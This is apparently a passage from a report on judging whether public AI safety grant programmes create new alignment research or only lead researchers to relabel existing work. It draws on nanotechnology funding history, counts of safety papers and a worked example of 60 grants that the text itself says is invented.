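The cheapest method is for the funder to ask applicants, before announcing the winners, what they would do with the same money if they could spend it on any research. Judges who did not know which text was which could then compare each answer with the proposal. If both described the same project, the call's topic probably made little difference to that applicant.

Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, who set up the Fast Grants programme for Covid-19 research, asked scientists they had funded a similar question. In their 2021 account of the programme, 78 per cent of the scientists said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. This suggests that funders' conditions matter a great deal, but the scientists were answering people who had just given them flexible money, and they could easily overstate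 how bold they would be. RoRI's *Why researchers change direction* proposes a better test, in which funders would give some researchers flexible money and compare their work with that of researchers on traditional grants.

Unrestricted money is also the wrong comparison for some purposes. An economist turned down by the Alignment Project would probably apply to an economics funder with its own rules, rather than receive £450,000 to spend on anything. A survey of additionality should therefore ask applicants what they expect to do if they are turned down, as well as what they would do with unrestricted money.

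### An invented programme of 60 grants

Suppose a government spends £27 million on 60 alignment grants of £450,000 each. An evaluator estimates that other funders would have paid for 40 per cent of the projects, which removes 24 and leaves 36. Specialists then read the proposals alongside each team's earlier papers and judge that a quarter of the 36 are existing work under a new name. Removing those nine leaves 27 alignment projects that the grants added, at £1 million each.

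If a quarter of all 60 projects were relabelled, an evaluator might subtract 15 for relabelling and 24 for other funding and get 21. This would remove some projects twice, because some of the 15 would be among the 24.

The nine relabelled projects may be good research that would have stopped without the grant. The evaluator leaves them out only because the aim was to get more alignment research. Both percentages are guesses, and the answer changes greatly with them:

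| Share that other funders would have paid for | A quarter of the rest relabelled | Half relabelled | Three-quarters relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 projects | 24 | 12 |
| 40% | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The cost of an additional project ranges from £750,000 in the top left corner to £4.5 million in the bottom right, for the same list of grants.

Two further effects could raise the total. First, when the government pays for a project that a foundation would have funded, the foundation keeps its money. If it spent half of what it saved on other alignment projects of the same size, these would replace 12 of the 24 lost projects, and the total would rise from 27 to 39. A foundation that specialises in AI safety would be quite likely to do this, while a general science funder might spend the money on chemistry.

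Rejected applicants could matter even more. If 800 people applied and the call led 5 per cent of the 740 who were rejected to do an alignment project anyway, they would add 37 projects, more than the 27 that the grants themselves produced. The 5 per cent is invented, but the Swedish results suggest that such an effect is possible. A programme with a high rejection rate might therefore do much of its good through the people it rejects, though the rest of them would have wasted their time applying.

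### What happened to the word "nanotechnology"

Researchers have studied relabelling most closely in nanotechnology, the control of matter at roughly one to 100 nanometres. Governments in the United States and Europe made it a priority around 2000 and increased its funding about tenfold over the next five years. In *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003), Eric Drexler, who popularised the term, complained that "work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology".

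One way to test such a complaint is to compare who uses a label with who can do the work. *Hedging your bets*, by Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, cites Woolley's 2007 study of the 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories, which found that only 298 (18 per cent) had nanotechnology capabilities. A count of the industry's firms based on the directories would have been more than five times too high.

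Granqvist and colleagues then studied how executives chose whether to use the label, collecting data while the decisions were being made rather than asking about them years later. Some executives claimed the label without having the technology, some had the technology but avoided the label, and many used the label with some audiences but not others. Technical capability alone did not explain these choices.

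These were companies looking for investors and customers, so the 18 per cent figure is weak evidence about professors. But counts of AI fairness and AI safety papers probably have errors in both directions too.

A label that researchers adopt to get funding can still organise real work. Rip and Voß point out in *Umbrella Terms* that nanotechnology became an established field under that name, while sustainability research became only partly established because several labels competed. Some researchers who begin by renaming their projects may later meet new colleagues, read different papers and change what they do.

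### How many AI safety papers there are

The best current count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one of the three conferences, which had yet to take place.

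| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| AI control | 9 |

The last two figures are low partly because the count leaves out preprints, reports and forum posts, where much of that work appears. Papers on ethics, fairness, truthfulness and general reliability are in a separate category, for which the post gives no total. Many of the robot and vehicle projects that NSF funded under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems might not count as safety here, since the definition centres on advanced AI and misalignment. An evaluator who relied on this count could conclude that NSF's programme had produced almost nothing.

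Other definitions give quite different totals. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) counted work on reliability as well as safety, but only in generative AI papers from five large companies and leading American universities. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, applied a broad definition to all AI research. Its result, reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, was 2 per cent for all countries and 5 per cent for American authors.

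| Count | Papers searched | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2021 | 0.6% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Observatory, via Semafor | 172,621 AI papers by American authors, 2017–2021 | 5% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |

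The first and third rows cover similar years but differ by a factor of eight. Neither is wrong, but a funder could make its programme look successful by using a narrow definition for the year before it and a broad one for the year after.

Search terms cause the same trouble in older fields. In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) found about 480,000 papers using a database's own nanotechnology category, 1.5 million by searching for words beginning with "nano", and 2.3 million after adding related terms such as "graphene" and "quantum dot". They also had to remove papers on sodium nitrite, because its formula, NaNO2, begins with "nano".

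### Who writes the papers and who pays

Universities probably write the most AI safety papers, but no count divides the papers cleanly among universities, companies and nonprofits, partly because many have authors from more than one of these groups. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers, although Google ranks first for highly cited papers.

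In the conference count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most a tenth of the total. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' work concentrates on alignment and testing.

Open Philanthropy is by far the most commonly acknowledged philanthropic funder, thanked in 120 of the conference papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. The post gives no figures for NSF or other public agencies, so it doesn't show how much of this research public money supported. Even a complete list of acknowledgements would be hard to interpret, because researchers often thank several funders for one paper. *Funding acknowledgement analysis* raises this difficulty in describing a way to trace nanotechnology grants. Also, a team paid with Open Philanthropy's contribution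 to the NSF programme might thank only NSF.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to the known safety organisations or funders. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, although the authors estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations. The other 804 papers could come from researchers who have taken up safety, or from researchers who now describe their existing work as safety. A language model that reads only titles and abstracts is unlikely to distinguish these cases reliably, because those are the easiest parts of a paper to relabel.

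### Signs of relabelling

An outsider can do better by reading the papers. Suppose a group that has spent years making language models smaller and faster wins a grant for "safe compression". If its next paper uses the same test data as before, measures only speed and accuracy, and mentions safety only in the first paragraph and the acknowledgements, the group has probably relabelled its work. If the group has changed direction, the paper might test whether compression makes a model more likely to answer dangerous questions. It would probably cite safety research that the group had never cited, and might have a new co-author who knows the subject.

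Dates are also useful evidence, since a paper submitted three weeks after a grant began almost certainly describes work the team had already done. Wording copied from the call, like the sentence in the Georgia Tech abstract, is weaker evidence. O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* that scientists can hurt themselves by trying too hard to address a funder's criteria, so a proposal that promises something for every criterion may reflect anxiety more than deceit.

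Reading the grantees' papers that do not mention the grant is also useful. In Norway and Switzerland, RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' work as a whole changed much less. Some researchers may have been careful about which papers they credited to which funder. Others may have done one new project on the side, which is a real but small change in direction.

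The strongest test of whether a call changed research or only its label is what researchers do when the money stops. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a nanoscientist who had been asked what would happen if the nano label began to doom grant applications found it tempting to assume that colleagues would simply relabel their work again. Researchers who drop a word but keep their experiments were probably relabelling, while those who also drop the experiments had been redirected, at least for a while.

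### What funders know and have not published

No public AI safety programme appears to have published an evaluation that compares its grantees with anyone else. NSF and the AI Security Institute have announced winners and described their projects. ARIA has explained frankly why it changed Safeguarded AI, but that explanation doesn't measure the results of the change. The Alignment Project is too new to judge by its papers. NSF has less excuse for not publishing an evaluation, since it chose its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects in 2023.

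The funders hold most of what an evaluator would need: the rejected proposals, the reviewers' marks, the reasons for ineligibility and the grantees' progress reports. They have good reason not to publish all this, because somebody could take an idea from a rejected proposal. But the Swedish foundation let Mancuso and Broström use every applicant's name, budget and publication list for research, and the two published only the combined results. A British or American funder could do the same under a confidentiality agreement.

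The AI Security Institute could learn a lot on its own by asking the 41 teams it shortlisted but did not fund whether they did the project anyway, how much of it they did, and who paid. If 30 of them had gone ahead with other money, many of the 60 winners could probably have done so too. If only five had, the case for the programme would be much stronger.
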